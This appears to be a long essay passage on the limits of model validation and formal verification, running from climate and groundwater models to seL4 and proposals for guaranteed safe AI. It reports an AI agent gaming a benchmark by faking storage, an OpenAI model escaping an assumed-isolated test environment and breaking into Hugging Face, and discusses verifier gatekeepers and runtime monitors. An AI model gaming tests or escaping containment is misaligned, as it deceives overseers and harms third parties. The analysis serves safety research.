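Oreskes became one of the best-known defenders of climate science without withdrawing the argument about models. In a 2007 essay on the scientific consensus, Oreskes wrote that there would be "grounds for some healthy skepticism" if the consensus rested only on models. But "one could reject all climate models and still accept the consensus position," because thermometers, tree rings, ice cores, boreholes and coral reefs all show warming. Svante Arrhenius had also predicted warming from the physics of carbon dioxide before computers existed. In a sample of 928 scientific abstracts from 1993 to 2003, Oreskes found none that presented evidence against human-caused climate change.

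Oreskes returned to the subject in *Models all the way down* (2011), a review of a book by the historian Paul Edwards. Edwards, who had co-edited the volume containing Norton and Suppe's chapter, argued that all climate data pass through models, so critics cannot dismiss the science for relying on them. Oreskes found this reply inadequate. If models were all that scientists had, she wrote, their knowledge would be "rather insecure". Some data depend on models much more than others, and she considered the temperatures from ice cores more reliable than projections of future warming. The same objection applies to Norton and Suppe, since showing that measurements and simulations both involve models does not show that they are equally reliable.

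This position is consistent with the 1994 paper, which never claimed that all knowledge of nature depends on numerical models. But models matter more to the case than Oreskes allows. One of the successful predictions in the 2007 essay is that warming would be strongest near the poles. Oreskes presents it as a deduction from theory, but the 1980 paper cited for it, by Syukuro Manabe and Ronald Stouffer, is a study of a global climate model. Oreskes also distinguishes the reality of climate change from its "tempo and mode", meaning how fast and in what way it will happen, on which scientists still disagree. Tree rings and ice cores can help show that the earth is warming, but a city deciding how high to build a sea wall also needs to know how fast it will warm, and for that it must rely largely on models.

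## What a proof about a computer program leaves unproved

Oreskes and colleagues accept one kind of verification. They write that the purely mathematical parts of a numerical model may be verifiable, "just as an algorithm within a computer program may be verifiable". An algorithm is a step-by-step method of calculation. A mathematician might prove, for example, that a groundwater code always finds the right heads for the equations and numbers it is given, and the proof would hold even if every transmissivity among those numbers were wrong.

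On this point, the 1994 paper cites the philosopher James Fetzer, who started a bitter dispute in 1988 over program verification. In computer science, verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Fetzer wrote that using such proofs as a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility". The 1994 paper uses the same phrase about establishing that a model represents the actual processes in a real system. It also notes that both fields were under pressure to give assurances about public safety, modelers about nuclear waste and computer scientists about missile guidance.

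### Smith's moonrise

The computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith described the basic problem three years before Fetzer. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith 1985) starts with a false alarm. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland indicated that a large group of Soviet missiles was heading for the United States. The people assessing the threat doubted it, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The alarm came from radar signals reflecting off the rising moon, which the system's designers had not expected.

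Smith argued that proving the program correct would probably not have prevented this. Designers begin with a model that has to leave out parts of the situation. Some traffic lights, for instance, detect vehicles by their metal, and bicycles often contain too little to trigger them. The designers then write a specification, which describes what the system should do, and a program, which describes how to do it. A proof of correctness shows that any system that obeys the program will satisfy the specification. But both are written in terms of the same model, and nothing in the proof connects that model to the world. Smith proposed calling the result "relative consistency", and thought calling it correctness was "somewhere between misleading and immoral".

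The specification can also fail to describe what people want. Suppose it requires two numbers, $A$ and $B$, whose product is a given number $C$. A program that always returns $A=1$ and $B=C$ provably satisfies it, though anyone who enters 14 presumably wants 2 and 7. If the programmer rules out 1 as an answer, the program can return −1 and −14.

A better specification of this kind would not have helped at Thule. Suppose the specification requires an alarm whenever the radar picks up strong echoes from beyond the horizon, and the program is proved to meet it. The alarm still sounds at moonrise, because the designers wrongly assumed that only missiles produce such echoes. Smith acknowledged that attempting a proof often exposes mistakes, since it forces people to state their model explicitly. Someone who had to write down the assumption about echoes might have thought of the moon. But the proof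 would be equally valid whether or not the assumption was true.

Simulations have the same limitation, because programmers build them from the same kind of model. Smith thought that only experience in the real setting could test the model itself. The United States was then planning a missile defence system that needed an estimated ten million lines of code. A real test of that system would have required a nuclear attack.

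### Fetzer and the "Gang of Ten"

Fetzer's (1988) objection in *Program Verification* concerned the computer itself. He distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which cause a physical machine to do things. One can prove theorems about an algorithm but can learn how a machine behaves only from experience, which never gives certainty. For example, a chip may overheat during a mathematically correct calculation.

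Fetzer's main target was C. A. R. Hoare, a founder of the field, who had written in 1969 that one could in principle deduce all the consequences of executing a program from its text. Ardis, Basili and eight other researchers (1989) called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" in a letter titled *Editorial Process Verification*. They said it attacked a parody, since specialists did not claim to provide absolute guarantees, and that the same reasoning would count against most of theoretical computer science. In his reply, Fetzer called them "The Gang of Ten", compared them to religious zealots, and invited them to ride along on cruise missiles that reprogram themselves in flight.

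Despite the insults, the two sides largely agreed about what a proof can show. Fetzer replied that researchers should not pursue program verification in the false belief that it can guarantee performance, and his ten critics denied holding that belief. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, argues that Fetzer's objection works only against someone who thinks proofs make testing unnecessary.

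In *Fetzer*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, Ladkin (2019) offers a quick refutation of the claim that verification is impossible. If the specification is a statement that is true whatever happens, one line of logic proves that a real program on a real machine satisfies it. The proof works only because the specification requires nothing of the machine. Fetzer's point applies once the specification requires the machine to do something, such as switch on a light.

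The strongest reply came from the logician Jon Barwise, whose *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989) treats program verification as applied mathematics. Every theorem in applied mathematics is about a mathematical model, and it applies to the world only as far as the model fits. If that made program proofs worthless, calculating a satellite's orbit would be worthless too. Barwise thought program proofs were in a better position than most applied mathematics, because people build computers and understand them fairly well. Some of Fetzer's opponents had invited his attack by committing what Barwise called the "Fallacy of Identification", confusing a model with the thing it models.

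Even Hoare's famous sentence was ambiguous in this way. The mathematician Richard Dudley pointed out that Barwise's article had left out the words "in any given environment" when quoting it. Barwise replied that an environment could be either a physical machine or a mathematical description of one. Hoare's claim is defensible if "environment" means the description, but Fetzer is right if it means the machine.

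Barwise's reply refutes the conclusion that there is little to gain from program proofs, but it does not refute Smith's argument, which Barwise adopted. Barwise distinguished a correct program from a correct computer system, which also has to work in its surroundings and with its users. Barwise wrote that modelling the computer or the solar system is "a piece of cake" compared with modelling a user's beliefs and desires. Nancy Leveson, one of the ten who signed the letter, later took a similar view, writing in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models".

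### What the seL4 proof covers

In 1985 the largest programs anyone had proved correct were a few hundred lines long. In 2009 Gerwin Klein, Kevin Elphinstone and colleagues announced a proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C code. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the machine directly and keeps other programs from interfering with one another. They proved, with a computer checking every step, that the C code always behaves as an abstract specification of the kernel allows. This means, for example, that the kernel never crashes if the proof's assumptions hold.

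The team listed those assumptions. The compiler, which translates C into machine instructions, had to be correct, as did some 600 lines of hand-written assembly code and the code that starts the machine. The hardware had to work as specified and be free of tampering. Later work extended the proof to the compiled machine code on some processors, so the compiler no longer had to be trusted on those processors, but the assumption about hardware remained.

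Testing could not have replaced this proof. A routine that takes two 64-bit numbers has $2^{128}$ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about $10^{22}$ years. A tester also can't safely generalize from a sample, because software that works on every input tested may still fail on another. Paulson compares software to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

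The proof was also useful in practice. Testing had found 16 defects in the C code before the main verification began, and the verification found 144 more. Engineers in a US military research programme later used seL4 in the mission computer of an unmanned helicopter. Professional attackers who had full control of one part of the software could not break into the rest.

The proof also depends on its assumption about the hardware. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many Intel processors that let ordinary programs read the kernel's memory. The flaw arose because the processors execute some instructions before checking whether they are allowed, a detail that the formal description of the hardware left out. The theorem about the code remained true, but the developers had to change the Intel version of the kernel to protect its memory.

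The seL4 developers still run tests. Klein told Paulson that they test code that the proof assumes is correct, versions of the kernel that the proof does not cover, the kernel's speed, and how it works with other software. They also test verified code to confirm that its interface is what they intended, which checks the specification.

Paulson writes that the evidence suggests people do not find bugs in verified code, and mentions a study of C compilers that found bugs only in the unverified parts of CompCert, a largely verified compiler. A 2017 study by Pedro Fonseca and colleagues is the nearest thing software has to a groundwater post-audit. It examined three verified distributed systems, which run across several computers, and found 16 bugs. The bugs came from false assumptions, mostly about the interfaces between verified and unverified code. Both studies support Smith's account of where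 a verified system is likely to fail, and also show that the proofs were effective.

### Krentsel and the model gap

AI agents now write a great deal of software, and programs can increasingly generate proofs along with the code. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) restates the older argument for this setting. In one example, an AI agent had to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves pieces of data and returns them on request. The agent's version was six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it did not store the data. The benchmark generated predictable test values, so the program regenerated them when asked.

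Krentsel and colleagues, who work at Berkeley, describe such cases with five terms:

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Program, $P$ | The code and its configuration | The faster store |
| Requirements, $R$ | The written statement of acceptable behaviour | Rules for saving and returning data, speed targets |
| Model, $M$ | The conditions that the evaluation represents or assumes | Types of machine, possible failures, test data |
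| Evaluator, $E$ | The procedure that accepts or rejects the program | Tests and the speed benchmark |
| World, $W$ | The real setting, including conditions nobody knows about | Customers saving whatever they like |

The programmer or agent keeps revising $P$ until $E$ accepts it, but three gaps can remain. An evaluation gap exists if $P$ violates $R$ under conditions that $M$ includes, usually because the tests missed a case. A requirement gap exists if $R$ differs from what people want, as in Smith's factoring example. The model gap is the difference between $M$ and $W$. The key-value store had a requirement gap, because nobody had specified that it must keep arbitrary data, and a model gap, because real data are not predictable.

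A sound proof closes the evaluation gap. Write $B(P,M)$ for everything the program can do under the conditions in the model, and $A(R)$ for all the behaviour that the requirements allow. The proof establishes that

$$B(P,M)\subseteq A(R)$$

(assuming that the software that checks the proof is itself correct). A user needs the same result for the real world, $B(P,W)\subseteq A(R)$. That would follow if the model covered everything the program can do in reality:

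$$B(P,W)\subseteq B(P,M)$$

The proof does not establish this last statement, which is about the world. The statement was false at Thule because the real sky contained a moon.

Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can certify that the model gap is closed in an open, changing world. Reasoning within $M$ cannot show whether $M$ leaves out anything that matters. Adding more detail, or even formally describing the whole world, would produce another model with the same limitation. Testing the program directly in the world avoids the model, but many conditions are too rare, expensive or dangerous to test, and others do not exist yet. For example, a program that works today may run out of memory after a graphics driver update.

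This is Hempel's problem of showing that a list of relevant circumstances is complete. The argument is just as strong for software as for an aquifer, but it does not measure how much is left unproved in each case. seL4's developers could list their main assumptions on a page and check many of them, which no groundwater modeller can do.

Krentsel and colleagues allow one exception, a setting with explicit bounds. Their example is an 8-bit adder, a circuit that adds two numbers from 0 to 255 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 256, so that 200 plus 100 gives 44. It has only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs. If people care only about the sums, and the circuit follows fixed rules for combining ones and zeros, both the requirement gap and the model gap can be closed. Timing, power use and heat would each need a larger model. The exception does not cover whether a manufactured chip follows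 those fixed rules, which is an empirical question. They have therefore certified something close to what Fetzer called an algorithm.

For everything else, Krentsel and colleagues propose a second loop around the first. When a deployed program misbehaves, the people responsible preserve the evidence and work out whether the program, the requirements, the model, the evaluator or a safeguard was at fault. They revise whatever was at fault, run the first loop again, and release the new version gradually, with a tested way to undo the change. They would require the key-value store to keep arbitrary data and test it with unpredictable values. Programs can also monitor important assumptions while they run and raise an alarm when one fails, sometimes before any harm is visible.

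Hydrologists similarly revise a model after a post-audit, but they may wait decades for the evidence, whereas a software company can release a program to a few users and withdraw it within minutes. The method works best when early failures are small and reversible. Krentsel and colleagues report that in July 2026 an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity test escaped an environment its testers had assumed was isolated and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Correcting the assumption afterwards could not undo the break-in. Krentsel and colleagues therefore want people to approve irreversible actions in advance, though those people will also have to rely on a model.

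## Safety proofs for AI systems that depend on a world model

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed that a powerful AI system should act only after a separate program has proved mathematically that its planned action is safe enough. Their co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, three prominent researchers who have warned that advanced AI could threaten humanity. The group considers testing too weak a safeguard. For example, OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated for several months before its release, but users got around its safety measures within a day.

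A safety proof for an AI system holds relative to a world model, a mathematical description of the system's surroundings. Its practical value therefore depends on how well the model matches those surroundings, the same question that Oreskes and colleagues raised about models of aquifers.

### How the proposal works

Suppose a town wants an AI system to run its ten wells. The proposal, called guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. The world model describes how pumping, rain and demand affect the water levels. The safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable, for instance that the chance of a well running dry within a year is at most one in a million. The verifier is a program that tries to prove that the AI system's pumping plan meets the specification in the world model, and the town carries out only the plans that pass. The result is a bound

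$$P_M(\text{harm})\le\varepsilon$$

where $P_M$ is the probability according to the world model and $\varepsilon$ is the limit in the specification, here $10^{-6}$.

The proof is about the plan, so nobody has to understand how the AI system arrived at the plan. This is attractive because people can prove very little about the inner workings of large neural networks.

The definition also requires the world model to cover "all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment" that matter to the specification. This makes Hempel's proviso a design requirement that the verifier cannot check using the model alone.

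Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained neural network that simulates the world in a way nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to be sound simplifications of fundamental physics rank higher still. The top option uses no world model, so the specification has to hold in every possible world. That would eliminate the model gap, but it works only for modest specifications. Without a world model, a verifier could prove that the AI system never orders more than 5,000 cubic metres of pumping a day, but not that the wells won't run dry, because that depends on the aquifer.

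Even a perfect model of physics would leave many questions unanswered. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. De Marsily's defence of groundwater models had the same weakness, since the properties of the site remained uncertain even though the physical laws were well established.

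### From modelled harm to real harm

Let $P_W$ be the true probability of an outcome in the world, and let $\delta$ be the total variation distance between the model and the world. This is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of outcomes:

$$\delta=\sup_A\left|P_W(A)-P_M(A)\right|$$

Harm is one such set of outcomes, so

$$P_W(\text{harm})\le P_M(\text{harm})+\delta\le\varepsilon+\delta$$

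The proof establishes the bound $\varepsilon$ but gives no information about $\delta$, the model gap measured as a probability. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million and $\delta$ is one in a thousand, the town can be sure only that the risk is below about one in a thousand.

This bound can be too pessimistic. A model may be badly wrong about when rain falls and still right about the chance that a well runs dry, and only errors about the well affect the risk. The bound can also make a system look safer than it is, because $\delta$ depends on what the AI system does. A system that searches for plans that look good in the model will also find plans that look good only because the model is wrong. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that has trained mostly in the main corridor of a warehouse. The robot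 discovers a little-used shortcut that its world model predicts is safe, but forklifts drive there. Measuring the model's accuracy in the corridor would have given a reassuring figure that did not apply to the shortcut.

Errors also accumulate over time. Suppose the world model has a chance of at most $\eta$ of being wrong at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a plan proved safe for $n$ steps will then meet its specification in reality with a probability of at least

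$$(1-\eta)^n$$

If $\eta$ is one in a million and the system acts once a second, this guarantee falls to 92% after a day and to about 7% after thirty days. The true figures may be much higher, since a wrong model does not always lead to harm, but the proof no longer supports those higher figures.

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg described the general problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which discusses the fear that a particle collider might destroy the earth. When an argument yields an extremely small probability, the chance that the argument itself is flawed may be much larger. Applied to a world model, their reasoning gives

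$$P(\text{harm})=P(\text{harm}\mid\text{adequate})\,P(\text{adequate})+P(\text{harm}\mid\text{inadequate})\,P(\text{inadequate})$$

Suppose the verifier has proved that the probability of harm is at most $10^{-6}$ if the model is adequate. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the model is inadequate, and that the probability of harm in that case is $10^{-3}$. The total risk is then at most $0.99\times10^{-6}+0.01\times10^{-3}$, or about $1.1\times10^{-5}$, which is about eleven times the proved bound. The table gives results for other assumptions.

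| Chance that the model is inadequate | Proved bound | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10^{-6}$ | $1.1\times10^{-5}$ |
| 1% | $10^{-9}$ | $1.0\times10^{-5}$ |
| 0.1% | $10^{-6}$ | $2.0\times10^{-6}$ |
| 20% | $10^{-6}$ | $2.0\times10^{-4}$ |

Making the proved bound a thousand times smaller reduces the total risk by only 9%, while making the model ten times less likely to be inadequate reduces it by about 80%. This difference matters for deciding where to put effort, because AI systems are making proofs much easier to produce. The 20% in the last row is the low end of Bredehoeft's estimate of how often new data overturn a hydrologist's conceptual model. That rate would not be a fair estimate for a microchip, but it is relevant to the example because the town relies on an aquifer.

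The figure of $10^{-3}$ is a guess, for the same reason that hydrologists have to guess the likelihood of "something else".

Testing can replace some of the guesswork, but very small risks need an enormous number of tests. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below one in a million, a tester needs $n$ trials without a failure, where

$$(1-10^{-6})^n\le0.05$$

This comes to about three million trials, which must be independent and take place under unchanged conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if an autonomous car drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. That is weak evidence, because a car that averaged one failure per million miles would pass the test 37% of the time. They add that conditions may change, since human drivers may drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once used to them.

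A tester who can run three million realistic trials has direct evidence of safety and hardly needs a world model. World models are most useful where such trials are impossible, which is also where $\delta$ is hardest to measure. Checking a model's predictions of everyday events is much faster, but may reveal little about how well it predicts rare ones. For example, the version of FourCastNet trained without strong hurricanes still forecast ordinary weather well.

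### The critics and the replies

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to a complete set of formal rules from which a proof could start. Proofs about the physical world would also need far more data on its current state than anyone could collect. In Dickson's view, predicting how dangerous a virus is would require simulating an entire human body at the molecular level, so nobody should expect a provably safe DNA synthesis machine.

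Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop that produced the first draft of the proposal and turned down co-authorship. Hatfield-Dodds objected that supporters talk about closed, well-understood domains when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but about general AI systems in the open world when arguing that they are important. Hatfield-Dodds thought formal tools could usefully add to current practice, but wanted to see a demonstration before believing stronger claims.

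Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal, replied to Dickson that physicists do have a complete formal account of everything that affects ordinary life, and that engineers have built reliable models and design rules on it. He also argued that a complex system without a proof of safety very likely has flaws, and that a sufficiently powerful AI system will find them.

Other participants were not persuaded about the physics. One objected that nobody has worked out from fundamental theory how water freezes without relying on measurements of freezing water. Scientists use different approximations for optical fibres, friction and fluids, and choose them partly because they are known to work. Another pointed out that even in software it is much easier to prove that a program does its own job than that it harms nothing else. A series of harmless-looking requests might trigger an unknown bug in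 a distant database server, and proving that this cannot happen would require a model of that server. Omohundro then described the narrower aim of protecting infrastructure from attacks by AI, rather than proving that a general AI system behaves well.

Nora Ammann, another co-author, replied that a world model only has to be sound, not exact. Everything a sound model implies is true, even if it leaves a lot undecided. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 is right whether the temperature turns out to be 20 or 49. This answers Dickson's point about data, because a rough bound may not require detailed knowledge of the starting conditions. It does not show that useful sound models exist for complicated systems, a claim Hatfield-Dodds called "risible".

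Dalrymple defended a similar view in The Cognitive Revolution's 2026 interview *Alignment with Awakening*. Dalrymple said that a world model supplies premises for proofs, rather than simulating the weather years ahead. From these premises, a very capable AI system might prove, for example, that the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1%. Such a proof would show that the risk is small "if science is true". Dalrymple imagines thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists auditing the premises with help from AI.

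This is the best case for the proposal, and climate science offers some support for it. Scientists can use an energy balance to put bounds on the earth's average temperature without knowing where rain will fall. But many harms depend on local facts, such as which power line has a tree growing into it, and a scientist cannot learn those facts by auditing the laws of electricity.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. One of their answers is that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that good enough world models are possible. This does not quite follow, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a proof of safety has to cover everything that could go wrong. An AI system with a poor model of the world can also do great damage by accident.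 Their stronger answer is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions that may be false, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so that other people can challenge them. The model gap is therefore no reason to prefer testing alone, which also assumes that the future will resemble the tests.

### Sets of models and conservative bounds

Supporters of the proposal have suggested several ways to make $\delta$ smaller or less dangerous. One is to replace the single world model with a set of models $\mathcal{M}$ and to require a proof that works for all of them. If the true distribution is in the set, then

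$$P_W(\text{harm})\le\max_{M\in\mathcal{M}}P_M(\text{harm})\le\varepsilon$$

and $\delta$ disappears from the bound.

Checking a plan against a set of models is one answer to the second premise of the 1994 argument, that different models fit the same data. The two models of the aquifer between two lakes forecast that pumping would lower the water table by 5 metres and by 2.5 metres. A verifier that used both would approve the wells if the town could tolerate a drop of 6 metres, and nobody would have to decide which model was right. But a third model, with half the recharge and half the transmissivity of the first, fits the same water levels and forecasts a drop of 10 metres. The verifier would account for that forecast only if somebody had included the third model in the set. A careful modeller would include it, because it differs from the first only in those two numbers. An unknown process,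 like the missing reactions in the ozone models, is much easier to leave out.

Using a set of world models also has drawbacks. Delgrange describes a related method, safe policy improvement, in which a learning system changes its behaviour only if the change is an improvement under every world model consistent with its data. Existing versions need a lot of data and do not scale to general settings. Dalrymple and colleagues would treat human behaviour similarly, by listing what people might do and having the verifier check each possibility. But if the list is long enough to be safe, few plans may pass. For example, nobody can prove that an autonomous car will avoid a collision if any oncoming driver may swerve into it at any moment.

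A second remedy is to use conservative bounds, which make a single model deliberately pessimistic. In the notation used for programs, the aim is to make the modelled behaviour $B(P,M)$ broad enough to be certain to include the real behaviour $B(P,W)$. This mainly addresses the part of the first premise about poorly known inputs, because a modeller who does not know a conductivity can often name a value that it almost certainly does not exceed.

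Ammann applied this idea to Dickson's virus. One might be able to guarantee, without simulating a body, that a virus cannot infect people. The test would check each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. This conservative test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and it would still depend on the biological premise that viruses have no other way into cells.

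A worst-case bound is conservative only about the dangers the modeller has considered. Groundwater forecasts that used worst-case assumptions include both a success and a failure. At the Idaho laboratory, these assumptions helped keep the forecast error on the safe side. At the Florida well field, the supposed worst case was too mild because the modellers had been pessimistic about the rain but not about how long the levels would keep falling.

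### Checking the model while the system runs

A third remedy is to compare the model with observations while the AI system is in use. If they disagree, the system hands control to a simpler backup. Dalrymple and colleagues note that switching a system off is not always safe, as with a self-driving car on a motorway, so the backup must be able to bring the system to a safe state. They also suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it stops unless the verifier approves it again.

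Ammann described one design that needs only a very short forecast. At each step, the verifier checks that, two steps ahead, the backup could still make the system safe. If not, the backup takes over immediately. The verifier doesn't try to prove that the advanced AI controller will be safe for years. For the town's wells, the backup might be to stop pumping and bring in water by lorry.

This remedy responds to the premise that a model which fits the past may fail when conditions change. It would probably have helped in the Coachella Valley, where the simulated water levels eventually departed from the measured ones. Checks can also reduce the risk in the earlier calculation, though the rate at which they catch failures still has to be justified. If monitoring catches 99% of the cases in which an inadequate model would have led to harm, a 1% chance of inadequacy adds only $10^{-7}$ to the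 total, which falls to about $1.1\times10^{-6}$.

Hatfield-Dodds approved of monitoring but remarked that it would be pointless if one really had a guarantee. This is a fair criticism of the name "guaranteed safe AI", but the proposal itself is consistent, because its guarantee was always conditional on the world model, which monitoring checks.

Monitoring works only if the warning comes while the backup can still prevent the harm. The first clear sign of a leak from a waste repository may come when contamination is already in the rock. An AI system cannot recall a pathogen it has released. Deciding when to switch to the backup also relies on a model, because someone has to know which states the backup can recover from.

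### Choosing systems that people have built

The remaining remedy is to use the method only where the world is simple enough. This answers the premise about open systems most directly, because it accepts the premise and looks for systems that are less open. Dalrymple and colleagues list among the easier tasks computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials and AI chips that work only in a certain place or for a limited time. They also point to bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

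A designer can sometimes leave the difficult question out of the proof. Omohundro's DNA synthesis machine would make only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. The proof would have to show only that nobody can make the machine depart from the list, not that the sequences are safe. Engineers can design a device so that such a claim is checkable. Biologists would still have to judge which sequences belong on the list, and they could be wrong.

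Ammann accepts such limits. She considers the approach suitable for electrical grids and supply chains, where the science is solid and chaotic behaviour does not dominate, but not for chatbots. In the interview, Dalrymple estimated that tasks accounting for 5 to 12% of GDP have specifications precise enough to allow only one correct answer. This matters because an untrustworthy AI system that can choose among several correct answers could use that choice to hide something harmful.

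The 2024 proposal was more ambitious, which gives some weight to Hatfield-Dodds's complaint. Its eight examples range from translating computer code to stabilizing the climate. For code translation, the world model consists of little more than the allowed inputs and the abilities of an attacker, so the remaining doubts are like those about seL4. In the climate example, an AI system designs geoengineering schemes "which verifiably stabilise the climate system" without damaging ecosystems. That would require trustworthy forecasts of regional rainfall and of how ecosystems respond to an intervention nobody has tried. All the premises of the 1994 argument apply to this example, and a flawless proof would add little reason to trust the climate model.

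### World models written by AI

The proposal would be limited to a few valuable systems if people had to write every world model by hand, so Dalrymple and colleagues hope that AI systems can write many of the models. Two studies from 2026 tested this on games, where researchers can know the right answer.

Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, asked five language models to turn written descriptions of situations into formal models with players, states, actions and probabilities. For nine simple games, the researchers had written reference models. They asked each language model to model each game three times, which produced 135 world models. All but one passed a strict mechanical audit, but only 28 matched the reference exactly. The audit checked, among other things, that the model ran and that its probabilities added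 up to one.

In engineering terms, nearly all the models would pass verification, but the validity of most would be in doubt. Some of the differences were plain mistakes. In one game, Claude Opus 5 added bids that the instructions ruled out, which turned a compact model into one with 101 states. A planner or verifier using this model would solve a different problem from the one described.

Djaffal and colleagues caution that some of the other mismatches are not errors, because their comparison also penalizes legitimate choices, such as splitting one state into two. On some games all five language models tended to differ from the reference, which suggests that the description allowed several reasonable models. When a language model was given the same prompt three times, it matched the reference every time in only 4 of 45 cases. This is another form of nonuniqueness, in which several models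 fit the same description rather than the same data. The researchers did not measure how often the differences would have changed a decision about safety.

All 135 models passed an automated checklist of required elements, so a regulator who relied on an audit and the checklist would have had no warning of the problem.

In *Algebraic World Model*, Pan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied a harder task, in which an AI agent had to learn the rules of an unfamiliar video game by playing it. The agent wrote its guesses as short programs, revised any that conflicted with what it saw, and translated the result into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It could then prove that no sequence of moves would win a level, including sequences it had never tried.

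The main experiment used two levels, with the budget for moves set one unit below the minimum needed to win. On the first level the minimum was 19 and the budget 18. Over six runs, three on each level, the agent produced six valid proofs that winning was impossible under its learned rules. In two of the runs, however, it got the minimum wrong. In one of these, it put the first level's minimum at 20 because it had not discovered that its block could collect fuel by growing onto it.

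That run still reached the right conclusion, since a budget of 18 is too small whether the minimum is 19 or 20. If the budget had been 19, the same rules would have produced an equally valid proof that a winnable level was impossible. Similarly, the wrong model behind the Blue River forecast happened to give nearly the right answer.

Pan and colleagues then checked whether the proofs about the learned rules also applied to the real game, and five of the six did. A proof could apply even when the learned model was imperfect if, for example, the model could reproduce every optimal way of winning. This is encouraging for the proposal because it shows that an incomplete model can support a true conclusion about the world, and that people can sometimes prove that it does.

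The researchers could prove this because the world was a computer game, and they searched every relevant move in its code. Nobody can do that for an aquifer or a power grid. In the two wrong runs, the agent also corrected its rules only after the researchers, who knew the true minimum, told it that a more efficient win existed.

The study offers some evidence that writing assumptions down helps people find the faulty one, which is the problem Duhem described. The researchers planted a false rule in a correct model and asked Claude Opus 5.5 to find a move that the model predicted wrongly. It succeeded in 16 of 42 attempts. When it also had a list of the rules that the proof relied on, it succeeded in 29, almost as often as when the researchers told it which rule was false.

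There is also evidence about monitoring. After the researchers changed the hidden mechanics of one game, the rules learned from the original rejected all 4,031 new moves tested. The change was large, with each click altering at least 110 cells of the screen instead of 38. In another game that had not changed, the rules wrongly rejected 0.05% to 0.53% of normal moves. At that error rate, a monitor checking a power grid once a second would raise about 40 to 460 false alarms a day.

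### ARIA's change of plan

The largest public effort to put these ideas into practice is a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed the programme and initially directed it. It began in 2024 and aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy and supply chains under mathematical guarantees. It also aimed to use that success to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

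ARIA cancelled a competition to fund specialized AI systems for the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, so the abilities needed would probably arrive without the programme's help. ARIA later dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware.

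Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026 and gives two reasons for the change in *Safeguarded AI*. AI had advanced faster than expected, so the programme moved £18 million from training AI systems to building tools for modelling and proof. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

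Neither reason for the revision is that world models cannot be made good enough, so the revision is not a concession to the argument about open systems. The new plan still aims to extend the tools to power grids, transport and medical devices. Dalrymple said in the interview that the original approach remained technically feasible and that the obstacles were political. The model gap is relatively small in cybersecurity, but ARIA chose that area because the need is urgent and because researchers had already shown, with seL4 and other systems, that verified software can withstand attack.

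One passage in the plan comes close to the critics' position. For climate, epidemiology and other scientific modelling, Ammann writes that the programme may need to shift "the verification target from correctness to consistency". Smith would have used "consistency" for every proof about a program, but Ammann suggests the change only for fields where the evidence is mixed and the causes are uncertain. A verifier could show that the parts of a climate model do not contradict one another, which would be useful, but the model could still predict rainfall incorrectly.

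According to the plan, as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit. The programme is funding tools to help them notice hidden assumptions and unusual cases. Dalrymple expects the first useful tools for modelling physical infrastructure at the end of 2027, and said in the interview that almost all of this work was still theoretical. Hatfield-Dodds is still waiting for a demonstration on physical systems of that scale.
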